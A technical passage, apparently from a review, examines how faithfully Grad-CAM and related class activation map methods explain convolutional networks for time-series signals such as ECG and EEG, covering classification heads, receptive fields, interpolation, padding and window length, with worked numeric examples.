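|---|---|---|---|---|---|
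| Activation | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 2.2 |
| Raw Grad-CAM | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| XGradCAM | 1.1 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.825 | 2.2 |

Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.1 and multiplies every activation by that number. The last cell lowered the score by 1.8, but after scaling it is three quarters as bright as the first. The second cell also has some colour, although its weight of zero means it had no effect on the score.

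A small change to the weights produces a different error. If the last weight were −1.2, the score would still be positive, at 0.4. But the mean weight would be −0.05, so no entry of the raw map would be above zero, and the ReLU would set the whole map to zero.

With one feature map, Grad-CAM can only return a scaled copy of the activations. Real networks have dozens or hundreds of feature maps, which Grad-CAM blends together. Draelos and Carin point out that each feature map in the blend still keeps its own pattern or has it reversed as a whole. Grad-CAM therefore cannot count a feature map for the class at one moment and against it at another, although a flattened head can.

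The bottom row of the table comes from XGradCAM, a variant that gives active cells more influence on the averaged weight, which is 0.275 in the example. The entries now add up to the class score, but the last cell still gets credit for 0.825.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes LayerCAM, a related method, as HiResCAM with negative gradients set to zero before the multiplication. In this example, LayerCAM would give 4, 0, 0, 0 and omit the evidence against the class. It is inexact even with a pooled head. In the earlier pooled example, it would discard the second feature map, and its entries would sum to 1.5 instead of the actual score of 1.0.

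Draelos and Carin also measured the discrepancy in trained networks. They trained two image networks with flattened heads on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and computed the distance between each map and the true contributions of the locations. In one network, Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because in these networks the HiResCAM map is the true contributions. The distances are hard to interpret without a scale, but they show that the error also occurs with trained weights, and in every class.

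Anyone choosing between the two methods by eye, or by how well they locate objects, would have picked Grad-CAM, the one that departs from the network's computation. Draelos and Carin showed paid online workers pairs of maps for 250 images, and for most classes the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% for the other method in the same network.

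Draelos and Carin conclude from this that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of model. This seems right if faithfulness means matching the model's arithmetic, because the arithmetic can be read directly from the network. Determining how the output changes when the highlighted samples are altered still requires an experiment.

### Heads with several layers

HiResCAM's guarantee holds only when the head is linear. Suppose the head has one hidden unit, which computes $\max(0, 1 - a)$ from the activation $a$ of a single cell, and the class score is 1 minus the result. The score is 0 when $a = 0$, rises to 1 at $a = 1$, and stays at 1 for larger $a$. At $a = 3$ the gradient is therefore zero, and both HiResCAM and Grad-CAM assign the cell a value of zero, even though its activation raised the score from 0 to 1.

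If the dense layers use ReLU and add no constants, HiResCAM's entries still sum to the class score, because doubling all the activations then doubles the score. Constants in the hidden layers break this equality. The total can also be correct when its division among the cells is wrong, as XGradCAM's row in the table shows.

Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for Grad-CAM or HiResCAM when the head has several dense layers or the map comes from an earlier layer. They know of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every network. When an explanation has to be trustworthy, they recommend CAM for networks with a pooled head, or HiResCAM for networks that end in a single fully connected layer.

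### Highlights where the network cannot see

A head with separate weights can ignore part of the input entirely. A map should never highlight a region that cannot affect the output, so such a head makes a clear test case. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests this on images, with a theorem about untrained networks and an experiment on a trained one.

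The theorem concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. The weights connecting the lower half of the image to the score are all zero. The remaining weights and the filters are drawn randomly from a normal distribution. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every position where the image is not black, including positions in the lower half, which cannot affect the score. The theorem's lower bound on this value rises with the brightness of the patch and, when there are many filters, roughly with the square root of their number.

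Grad-CAM's final ReLU plays a large part in this result. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer gives an equally probable network and reverses the sign of the raw map, so the raw map averages zero across random networks. The ReLU discards the negative chance values and keeps the positive ones, which a reader would mistake for evidence. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM forces the values in the unseen half to be zero, but it does not imply that Grad-CAM systematically favours that half.

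Because training might remove the effect, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a modified VGG16, an image network that ends in three dense layers. Its last feature maps are grids of 14 by 14 cells, and they fixed at zero all the weights from the lower nine rows of each grid to the first dense layer. The upper five rows also respond to pixels further down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24%) could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of the standard test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

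For the test, they made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. They made one set by joining pieces of two photographs and the other with an image generator. They then computed each map's norm within the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a share of the whole map's norm.

Grad-CAM's average share was 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated pictures, while HiResCAM's was 0 on both. Six other methods, which also multiply each whole feature map by one number, ranged from 18.5% to 55.8%. A uniformly bright map would have scored 49%, because the norm is not proportional to area. In a map with a share of 22.7%, the strip holds about 5% of the sum of the squared values. Any share above zero is an error here. Grad-CAM's error was moderate on average, but the shares varied widely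 between pictures.

HiResCAM's perfect result follows from the design of the test. The mask makes the gradients in the lower nine rows exactly zero, and HiResCAM multiplies by those gradients, so its map is zero there too. This does not show that the rest of the map was right, and nobody can guarantee that it was for a model with three dense layers.

HiResCAM's map was also misleading in this experiment. Nine of its 14 rows were zero, so the enlarged map was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image had no effect on the network's score. Pixels in the rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, could affect the score through the receptive fields of cells higher up, but the map could never show this. An enlarged HiResCAM map places all of a cell's contribution around the cell's own position, so a blank area does not prove that the network ignored the pixels there.

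The same reasoning applies to one-dimensional signals. If a signal network's head gave no weight to the end of the window, Grad-CAM would still highlight it. The percentages, however, come from one deliberately damaged image network, and a network with smaller differences between its weights would produce smaller errors.

### Which signal networks meet the condition

A pooled head cannot have such a blind spot, because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole window. It cannot use a feature at the start and ignore the same feature at the end. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend their theorem's restriction to a single linear layer by noting that most networks since ResNet have ended in one. But ResNet pools before that layer, which rules out the mask in the theorem.

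This is a good defence of Grad-CAM for time series, because several standard networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer. FCN has this structure, as does the time-series version of ResNet, which has nine convolutional layers. *InceptionTime* (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas et al., 2019) describes a network that applies filters of lengths 10, 20 and 40 in parallel and ends the same way.

InceptionTime is an ensemble of five such networks and outputs the mean of their probabilities. Each network's raw map exactly divides that network's own class score. Averaging the five maps would therefore divide the mean class score rather than the mean probability that the ensemble outputs.

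The pooled head doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on public benchmarks. In their 2018 review, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared nine networks on 85 single-channel datasets. The two with global average pooling, ResNet and FCN, came first and second. Networks with different heads usually differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, but it gives no reason to avoid it. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) reduced FCN's design to 9,814 trainable parameters, 2.34% as many as an Inception network. It reached a mean accuracy of 84.62%, against 84.91% for InceptionTime. They used CAM to explain its multichannel version.

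The other networks in the 2018 review have different endings, as do many that researchers use for ECG, EEG and human activity:

| Network | Head | Raw Grad-CAM exact? | HiResCAM exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, ResNet, a single Inception network | Average pooling, one linear layer | Yes | Yes |
| Time-CNN, EEGNet | Flattening, one linear layer | No | Yes |
| MCNN, t-LeNet, MCDCNN | Several dense layers | No | No guarantee |
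| Encoder | Attention, one linear layer | No | No guarantee |
| DeepConvLSTM | Recurrent layers | No | No guarantee |

The answers in the table apply to the class score before softmax or a similar function, and to feature maps that feed directly into the head. "No" means the match fails in general, though it could occur by chance.

EEGNet, a small network for brain–computer interfaces by Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2016), closely resembles the four-cell example. For a one-second window at 128 samples per second, its pooling layers leave four cells per feature map, and each cell has its own weight for each class. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to EEGNet's final convolutional layer. If the network keeps its published classification head, Grad-CAM averages weights that training could set differently for each part of the window.

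These separate weights let EEGNet use the timing of a deflection. One of its tasks is to detect the P300, a brain response about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something unexpected. Lawhern and colleagues cut each window to start when the picture appears, so a deflection means something different early and late in the window. Replacing the head with global average pooling would make the Grad-CAM map exact, but it would discard much of this timing information and could harm the classifier. HiResCAM leaves the classifier unchanged and needs the same single backward pass as Grad-CAM. It is exact here because the local average pooling just before the flattening is linear.

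The ECG network in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network* (2019) appears to belong to the same group, because its description includes no global pooling, only one dense layer after the last convolutional block. The network shortens its 4,096-sample input by a factor of 4 four times, leaving 16 cells. The recordings last 7 to 10 seconds at 400 samples per second, and zeros fill the rest of the input. For a 7-second recording, the zeros take up nearly a third of the input, or about five cells. Grad-CAM's average includes the weights for those cells, so weights for a stretch without heartbeats would affect how the heartbeats are coloured.

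*Diagnosing Cardiac Abnormalities from 12-Lead Electrocardiograms Using Enhanced Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses a mixed head, which passes the mean and maximum of each feature map to one dense layer, along with hand-crafted measurements such as the width of the QRS complex. For example, a feature map with values 0, 1, 4 and 1 adds 3.5 to the score if its mean has a weight of 1 and its maximum a weight of 0.5. HiResCAM correctly divides this into 0, 0.25, 3 and 0.25. Grad-CAM gives 0, 0.375, 1.5 and 0.375, so the peak is 4 times as high as its neighbours when it should be 12 times as high. Neither map can include the hand-crafted measurements, because they bypass the feature maps. A network could therefore base its decision mainly on the QRS width while its map highlighted something else.

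*Deep Convolutional and LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks for Multimodal Wearable Activity Recognition* (Ordóñez and Roggen, 2016) proposed DeepConvLSTM, a network for activity recognition. *On the Use of a Convolutional Block Attention Module* calls it one of the most popular designs in the field. After four convolutional layers, recurrent layers process the cells in order and carry a memory from each to the next. Gates computed from the signal multiply what enters and leaves the memory. One cell's effect on the class score therefore depends on the other cells, so a map has no fixed set of separate contributions to recover.

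Ordóñez and Roggen's comparison network has dense layers instead of recurrent ones, and *Multivariate CNN Model for Human Locomotion Activity Recognition* describes a smartphone network with a 1,000-unit dense layer before the final layer. These heads are also nonlinear, so switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM would remove the averaging but not make the map exact.

### Contributions of cells and contributions of samples

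Even the exact maps divide the class score among cells rather than individual samples. Each cell's activation depends on its whole receptive field, which is 14 samples long in FCN and far longer in many other networks. If a cell contributed exactly 1.0 to the score, the decisive samples could be anywhere in its receptive field.

Some of the contribution may come from parts of the signal where no event occurs. Filters have bias terms, so a feature map can be active on a flat line. Suppose a map has 100 cells, with an activation of 3 at a single abnormal beat and 1 everywhere else, where the signal is flat. The activations sum to 102 units, 99 of which come from flat cells. An exact map shows this correctly, because it measures contributions relative to an activation of zero. A cardiologist would more likely want to know how much the beat added compared with a flat line, which is only 2 units.

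Karjauv's experiments with photographs show that a cell can hold evidence from a distant part of the picture. Swin, an image network that uses self-attention, recognised the correct class in at least one background cell in 89.2% of the pictures. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 35.8%. Many background cells had evidently received their evidence from the object, so a map would colour the background for evidence that came from the object. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%.

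## How precisely one map can locate an event in time

"Resolution" can refer to three properties of a Grad-CAM map. Cell spacing, the number of input samples between neighbouring cells, determines how many values the network computed. The receptive field limits how precisely a reader can link a high value to particular samples. Interpolation makes the map smoother without adding information.

### Computing the spacing and the receptive field

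Let layer $l$ have filters of length $k_l$ and a stride of $s_l$, with pooling layers counted as layers too. Its cell spacing $d_l$ and receptive field $r_l$, both in input samples, are

$$d_l = \prod_{i=1}^{l} s_i, \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1 .$$

The second formula includes the earlier strides because a filter in layer $l$ slides over cells that are already $d_{l-1}$ samples apart, so each filter position after the first extends the reach by that distance.

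An example ECG network has five layers, each with filters seven positions wide and a stride of 2. Its input is a 10-second window with 250 samples per second. Each layer pads its input with three zeros at each end, which keeps the first cell centred on the first sample.

| Layer | Cells | Cell spacing | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 2 samples (8 ms) | 7 samples (28 ms) |
| 2 | 625 | 4 samples (16 ms) | 19 samples (76 ms) |
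| 3 | 313 | 8 samples (32 ms) | 43 samples (172 ms) |
| 4 | 157 | 16 samples (64 ms) | 91 samples (364 ms) |
| 5 | 79 | 32 samples (128 ms) | 187 samples (748 ms) |

A QRS complex lasts about 100 ms. Neighbouring cells in the last layer are further apart than that, and each cell's receptive field is more than seven times as long as the complex. At 80 beats per minute, beats are 750 ms apart, so each cell depends on about one full heartbeat. The receptive fields overlap, so a single sample can influence five or six cells. A longer window would add cells but would not change their spacing or the length of their receptive fields.

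### What interpolation adds

Linear interpolation stretches the last layer of this network to the length of the signal by inserting 31 values between each pair of neighbouring cells. A lone active cell becomes a triangle 256 ms wide at its base, whether the event lasted 20 ms or 100 ms. The triangle peaks at the cell, so the apparent time of an event is always a multiple of 128 ms. The relative heights of two neighbouring cells may carry some finer timing information, but using it requires knowing how the feature map's response changes as an event moves between them, which the interpolation formula doesn't include.

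Interpolation can also shift the whole map. Without padding, the same network produces a map of only 73 cells, and the first is centred 93 samples into the window. Software that stretches these cells over all 2,500 samples places the first one at or near the start, 300 to 370 ms too early.

Published figures rarely show the individual cells of a Grad-CAM map. *CoAt-Mixer*, a study of thickened heart muscle, resized a map of 125 cells to fit a picture of the ECG. On a ten-second trace, each cell would cover 80 ms, but the picture shows a continuous band of colour.

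*Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed, 2025) applies Grad-CAM to PhaseNet, a network that detects the arrival of seismic waves. Each input window contains 3,001 samples at 100 samples per second. The paper describes the map from the final convolutional layer as coarse and interpolates it linearly to the length of the window. PhaseNet shortens the series in four steps, each with a stride of 4, then lengthens it in four more. At the shortest point, cells are 256 samples apart, so interpolation would turn a single active cell into a triangle about five seconds wide. The published highlights extend only several tens of samples around an arrival, so the map must come from a layer with much closer cells. Because cell spacing varies between layers in such a network, readers need to know the chosen layer's spacing to judge how precise the map is.

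Abdullin and colleagues take the width of the highlight as a sign that PhaseNet relies on the shape of a wave's onset, not just its first sample. They may be right, but interpolation and a wide receptive field would broaden the highlight even if a single sample had been decisive. Their comparison of two events is more informative. The highlight was broader for the event with more background noise, and interpolation cannot explain this difference because it was the same for both maps.

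### Why the colour can appear beside the event

A plotted map places each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field, but the event that produced the value may lie elsewhere in that field. Suppose the first four layers of the ECG network respond exactly at the QRS complex, and a filter in the fifth layer has all its weight on the last of its seven positions. Each fifth-layer cell then takes its value from the fourth-layer cell three positions, or 48 samples, after its centre, so the colour appears 192 ms before the complex.

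Training does little to prevent such a shift. If the network ends in global average pooling, the class score depends on the mean of the feature map, which is almost the same whether the weight is on the last position or in the middle. The raw Grad-CAM map would still match each cell's contribution exactly, but would show it in the wrong place.

Filters that combine several events make the position even more ambiguous. A cell that measures the delay in first-degree atrioventricular block needs both the P wave and the QRS complex in its receptive field, but the cell need not be centred on either.

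### The effective receptive field

The formula for the receptive field gives the furthest samples that can influence a cell, but samples near the centre usually have much more influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured influence by the gradient of a cell with respect to each input value. They used the term "effective receptive field" for the region where this influence is not negligible.

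Central samples have more influence because more paths connect them to the cell. Take three layers with filters three positions wide, a stride of 1 and all weights equal to 1. The receptive field is seven samples long, and the number of paths from each sample to the cell is

$$1,\; 3,\; 6,\; 7,\; 6,\; 3,\; 1 .$$

For $n$ layers with filters of length $k$, these numbers are the coefficients of $(1 + x + \dots + x^{k-1})^n$. They approach a bell curve as $n$ grows, with a standard deviation of

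$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

The effective receptive field therefore grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical one grows linearly. Luo and colleagues extended the argument to random weights and found roughly square-root growth in their simulations.

With strides, each layer's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its input's cell spacing:

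$$\sigma^2 = \sum_l \frac{k_l^2-1}{12}\, d_{l-1}^2, \qquad d_0 = 1 .$$

For the five-layer ECG network, this gives $4 \times (1+4+16+64+256) = 1364$, so $\sigma$ is about 37 samples, or 148 ms. A little under two thirds of the paths start in the central 75 samples. That stretch lasts 300 ms, much shorter than the theoretical 748 ms but three times as long as a QRS complex.

Trained weights are neither equal nor random, so these figures are only a guide. Luo and colleagues also measured a trained network that labels the parts of street scenes. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide. Training widened its effective receptive field from about 100 pixels to about 150, still less than a third of the theoretical width. They also found that replacing 3 of 15 ordinary layers with layers of stride 2 significantly enlarged the effective receptive field. Shortcuts that let the signal skip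 layers, as in ResNet, make it smaller.

Even when the effective receptive field is narrow, a cell's value can come mainly from samples away from the field's centre, because a sample's contribution depends on its size as well as its number of paths to the cell. In the three-layer example, a spike of height 10 at the edge adds 10 to the cell, while a ripple of height 1 at the centre adds 7. In an ECG, the QRS complex is usually much taller than everything around it, so it can dominate cells centred well to either side.

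Some papers use "effective receptive field" to mean the theoretical receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) defines the effective receptive field as everything in the input that can influence a unit. Francis and Darr (2025), in *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, report an effective receptive field of about 200 time steps for their network and cite Luo and colleagues for the method. But they used the formula for the theoretical receptive field, so the 200 steps are an upper limit on the effective one.

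### Networks with one cell per sample

The standard networks for time-series benchmarks use a stride of 1 throughout, so their maps have one cell for every input sample and need no interpolation. The networks' receptive fields, however, differ greatly.

| Network | Filter lengths | Cell spacing | Receptive field | At 250 samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 8, 5, 3 | 1 | 14 | 56 ms |
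| ResNet | 8, 5, 3, three times over | 1 | 40 | 160 ms |
| A single Inception network | up to 40, six times over | 1 | 235 | 940 ms |
| The five-layer example | 7, five times over | 32 | 187 | 748 ms |

The filter lengths for the first two networks come from Wang and colleagues, and those for the third from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. The Inception network's map can have a value for every sample, with 32 times as many cells per second as the five-layer example, and still be more blurred because each cell depends on a longer stretch of signal. Its effective receptive field is probably much narrower than 235 samples, because shorter filters and shortcuts run alongside the longest filters. Paths that use only the length-10 filters span just 55 samples.

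Šarčević and Frid's study of depression shows how easily the two properties are confused. They state that the features inside their network have reduced temporal resolution, and they interpolated the Grad-CAM map back to the window's 400 samples. But they describe the network as a standard InceptionTime, which has no strides, so the map would already have had 400 values and interpolation would have changed nothing. At 200 samples per second, the receptive field of 235 samples covers almost 1.2 seconds, more than half of the two-second window. Šarčević and Frid also looked for brief patterns over time, but found them too unstable across subjects and training runs to interpret. The wide receptive field may have contributed to this, although their other methods, which assign values directly to input samples, did not produce stable patterns either.

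Ismail Fawaz and colleagues wanted a large receptive field because they expected long patterns to require one. FCN's short receptive field of 14 samples makes its map precise, but it covers only 56 ms of this ECG, so no single cell can respond to the width of a whole QRS complex, let alone the delay after a P wave.

Removing the strides from the five-layer network would reduce its receptive field from 187 samples to 31. Restoring it with the same filter length would take 31 layers and, with the same number of filters per layer, 32 times as many cells in total as the original network. Dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the samples under a filter, need less computation. With spacings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples, five layers produce a map with one value per sample, but each value still depends on 187 samples of the signal.

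Ragonesi and colleagues preferred their stride-1 network partly because interpolation risks losing fine detail. With one time step per millisecond, its receptive field lasts only 25 ms, yet the Grad-CAM maps were broad, particularly within the QRS complex. Neither the spacing between time steps nor the receptive field can explain highlights much wider than 25 ms, so a broad highlight in this network probably reflects features spread over a broad stretch of the signal.

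### Taking the map from an earlier layer

An existing network with large strides still has closely spaced cells in its earlier layers. In the five-layer example, moving from the last layer to the third reduces the spacing from 128 to 32 ms and the receptive field from 748 to 172 ms.

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, made maps for a network that predicts sex from a 10-second ECG. The network's last convolutional layer had only five cells, one for every two seconds, so they used the layer before it. Two physicians examined the maps for the recordings that the network had classified with the greatest certainty. They found no part of the waveform that consistently matched the highlights, and they trusted the network less than before. Most maps did not mark the same part of each QRS complex.

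Coarse cells can produce this inconsistency even if the network treats every beat alike, because successive beats fall at different distances from the nearest cell. With a spacing of 128 ms, the highlight could be up to 64 ms early for one beat and 64 ms late for the next. The inconsistency could also have other causes, since the network was only 74% accurate and the physicians suspected that poor recordings had affected it. Storås and colleagues suggest training on a single median beat instead, so that each map covers only one QRS complex.

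Using an earlier layer also loses the exact match between the map and the class score that a pooled head otherwise guarantees. Suppose a feature map in the third layer has a value of 4 at each of ten beats, but only one of them, a premature beat, raises the score after the later layers. The gradient is 0.5 at that beat's cell and zero at the others. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over time and gives every beat the same weight, so the map locates the beats more precisely but shows all ten as equally bright, without indicating which one raised the score.

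Differences between layers' maps can reflect how Grad-CAM works more than what the network has learned. *HPRNet* applied Grad-CAM to three layers of a heartbeat classifier. The shallow layer's map mainly highlighted the QRS complex, while the deeper layers' maps also covered the regions around the P and T waves. The paper concludes that deeper layers learn broader features of the beat. This is plausible, but deeper layers also have wider receptive fields, which would widen the highlighted area whatever features they had learned.

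Late layers can also have closely spaced cells in networks that shorten their input and then restore its length, such as PhaseNet. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) compared layers in one such network, which outlines the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound videos. Maps from the network's narrowest part were coarse and diffuse, while those from a late layer followed the ventricle closely in all five frames. But the network's task is to draw that outline, so features near its output would resemble it anyway, and a sharp map from such a layer is weak evidence about which parts of the input the network used.

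### LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed a method for earlier layers that gives every cell its own weight. *Classification and localization of maize leaf spot disease*, which applies it to photographs of leaves, states the formula. For a signal, it becomes

$$\max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_k \max\!\Big(0,\, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_t}\Big)\, A^k_t\Big) .$$

In the ten-beat example, LayerCAM assigns $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ to the premature beat and zero to the other nine. It thus keeps the finer spacing and still identifies the beat that raised the score.

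*Relevance-CAM* (2021) reports that gradient-based maps become noisy at intermediate layers and attributes this to shattered gradients, which resemble noise in deep networks. Grad-CAM averages gradients over time, which suppresses some of this noise but also the differences between beats, whereas LayerCAM keeps both.

Jiang and colleagues combine LayerCAM maps from several layers, using deep layers for the rough location and shallow ones for the detail. They tested the method on locating and outlining objects in images, which tests plausibility. A combined map has no single cell spacing or receptive field, so its precision is harder to state.

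*Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* (2021) also uses a separate gradient for each cell, but in the layer before pooling. Its network divides the series into segments and gives each segment its own class weights. The paper uses the same formula as HiResCAM, which keeps these weights separate in the map but does not change the cell spacing or the receptive field.

### Multiplying by a map of the input

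Multiplying the interpolated Grad-CAM map by a second map that has a value for every sample can make a blurred highlight look sharp. Guided Grad-CAM takes this second map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient. Ragonesi and colleagues found that the product highlighted narrower features than Grad-CAM alone and judged it the most precise of their three methods.

Grad-CAM only determines which stretches of the second map remain visible, so all the detail within a highlight comes from the second map, which Ragonesi and colleagues describe as not focused on any particular class. They also took absolute values of the product of the two maps, so their final maps do not distinguish positive from negative values.

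The multiplication can remove the event that produced the highlight. In the earlier example, the colour appeared 48 samples before the QRS complex. If only one cell is active, linear interpolation spreads its value over 32 samples on either side, so the Grad-CAM map is zero at the centre of the complex. The product is zero there too, however strongly the second map marks it. But any small values in the second map near the active cell remain, and rescaling the product to between 0 and 1 makes them bright.

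Francis and Darr combine maps from two separate models. One version of their method multiplies an interpolated Grad-CAM map from a convolutional network by an attention map from a transformer that processes the same signal. The convolutional network does not use the transformer's attention, so the fine detail in the product cannot show which samples that network relied on.

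## How window length and hop change the map

A longer window makes a Grad-CAM map coarser only if the map keeps the same number of cells, so that each cell covers more time. If the network's strides stay the same, a longer window adds cells instead. The map can still change, because pooling, padding and scaling all depend on what else the window contains. The hop matters only when the maps of overlapping windows are combined into one map of the whole recording.

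### Fixed strides or a fixed number of cells

The five-layer ECG network from the earlier example has one cell every 128 ms. With global average pooling at the end, the same trained weights accept a window of any length. A designer can instead keep the number of cells at 16, either by resampling every input window to 500 samples or by pooling the last feature maps into 16 equal groups.

| Window | Cells with fixed strides | Cell spacing | Cell spacing with 16 cells |
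|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 16 | 128 ms | 125 ms |
| 10 s | 79 | 128 ms | 625 ms |
| 30 s | 235 | 128 ms | 1.9 s |

Resampling does more damage than pooling. Resampling 30 seconds to 500 samples leaves about 17 samples per second, so a QRS complex covers fewer than two samples and the network may not detect it. The receptive field also grows from 748 ms to about 11 seconds. Pooling after the convolutions leaves the filters at their original scale, so a feature map can still respond to a single QRS complex. However, the map shows only which 1.9-second stretch contained the complex, and at 80 beats per minute that stretch holds two or three beats.

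The Grad-CAM map for *PG-MCTFormer*, a network that recognises imagined movements from EEG, has 17 pooled time bins. The paper reports only that the evidence builds up from the middle of the imagined movement towards the later bins, which is a suitable level of detail for this map. Doubling the window while keeping 17 bins would make each bin cover twice as much time.

When the receptive field is longer than the window, lengthening the window makes the map more informative about timing. A half-second window gives the five-layer network 125 samples and four cells, but the receptive field is 187 samples. The two middle cells depend on every sample in the window, the first on 94 and the last on 122. A high value at the second cell could therefore come from anywhere in the window. Samples near a cell's centre usually have more influence, so the map may still indicate roughly the right place,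 but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

In *Exploring how deep learning decodes anomalous diffusion via Grad-CAM*, Bae, Baek and Jeong (2024) trained one network to recognise the type of random motion that produced a particle's track, using tracks of 10 to 1,000 time steps. They divided each track into as many equal intervals as the last layer had cells and gave each interval the value of one cell. The network has 17 convolutional layers. If each filter is at least three positions wide, as is usual, a cell's receptive field covers at least 35 steps, more than three times the length of the shortest track. A Grad-CAM value for part of a ten-step track therefore gives very little information about that part, whereas cells at opposite ends of a 1,000-step track depend on different data.

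### The same picture for a shrinking share of the score

Suppose a network ends in global average pooling, and one of its feature maps has a value of 5 at the four cells of an event and 0.1 at every other cell. The map's weight for the class is 1, and the constant is zero.

| Window | Class score | Event's contribution | Event's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (16 cells) | 1.33 | 1.25 | 94% |
| 10 s (79 cells) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 73% |
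| 30 s (235 cells) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 46% |

Dividing the map by its largest value gives 1 at the event and 0.02 elsewhere in all three windows. In the 30-second window, more than half of the class score comes from the cells at 0.02, but these look blank, so a reader would conclude that the event decided the prediction in every window.

Printing the event's share next to the map would reveal this. The share is the sum of the raw map over the highlighted stretch divided by the sum over the whole window. For a network with a pooled head, this is exactly the event's share of the class score, excluding the constant.

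The example also shows why a network trained on short windows may fail to detect the same event in long ones. The class score falls from 1.33 to 0.18 because the network takes the mean over time. If it took the maximum instead, the event would contribute 5 in every window.

### The edges of a window

When layers pad their input with zeros, any cell whose receptive field extends past either end of the window mixes these zeros with the signal. In the five-layer network, this affects three cells at each end of the map, regardless of window length. These six cells make up 38% of the map for a 2-second window, 8% for a 10-second window and 3% for a 30-second window.

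Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Think It Twice*, measured how far the effect of padding spreads in three trained network designs. They set the filters to compute moving averages and fed in a constant signal of 1, so any value below 1 had to come from the added zeros. One network estimates heart rate from 8-second windows (256 samples) of a smartwatch's optical sensor signal. Padding affected over half of its activations after the fifth convolutional layer and all of them in the last two. Another network, which detects epileptic seizures from EEG windows of 1,024 samples, has only three convolutional layers and short filters. Padding affected about 3% of its last layer's activations. The study measured activations rather than saliency maps, but Grad-CAM builds its map from those activations, so the distortion carries over to the map.

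Padding can create a highlight where nothing happened. If a trace rests at a value of 2, padding it with zeros creates a sudden jump at the border, and a filter that responds to steep upstrokes will respond there. One remedy is to give the network some of the real signal from outside the window and discard the outer cells. Kechris and colleagues trained the heart-rate network this way, extending each window backwards by at least the receptive field of the deepest layer. Its mean error fell from 3.84 to 3.36 beats per minute.

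A border can also cut an event in two. If windows start at random times, an event of length $e$ that falls at least partly inside a window of length $L$ is incomplete with probability

$$\frac{2e}{L+e} .$$

When a window of length $L$ overlaps an event of length $e$, it may contain only part of the event. On average, this happens in a fraction $2e/(L + e)$ of the overlapping windows. For a half-second event, that is 40% with 2-second windows, 10% with 10-second windows and 3% with 30-second windows. A QRS complex cut in half ends abruptly and may look like some other abnormality. In first-degree atrioventricular block, a window border between the P wave and the QRS complex removes the delay that defines the condition, so the network can't measure it. A hop no longer than $L - e$ guarantees that at least one window contains the entire event.

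### A new length usually means a new model

So far, the same trained weights have processed every window. In practice, researchers usually retrain when they change the window length, and the new network may rely on different evidence.

Accuracy often rises with window length. In *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition*, Ul Haq, Brusey and colleagues (2026) classified 16 construction tasks from motion sensors on 13 people, testing each classifier on a person who was not in its training data. With a hop of 1 second, their best classifier was 68.8% accurate on 2-second windows, 77.5% on 5-second windows and 82.2% on 10-second windows. They suggest that longer windows capture complete cycles of movement, such as a full paint stroke. These classifiers used summary statistics such as means and variances, so there were no Grad-CAM maps to compare. If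 a convolutional network showed the same pattern, it might rely on the shape of half a stroke in a 2-second window and on the rhythm of several strokes in a 10-second window. A broader highlight in the longer window would then be correct, because the network would be using evidence spread over more time.

Comparisons of window length rarely change only the length. In *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), another study of activity recognition, 10-second windows gave better results than 5-second ones on two datasets. On one of them, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.727 to 0.833. However, the 5-second model was also smaller, which the paper gives as a likely reason for part of the difference.

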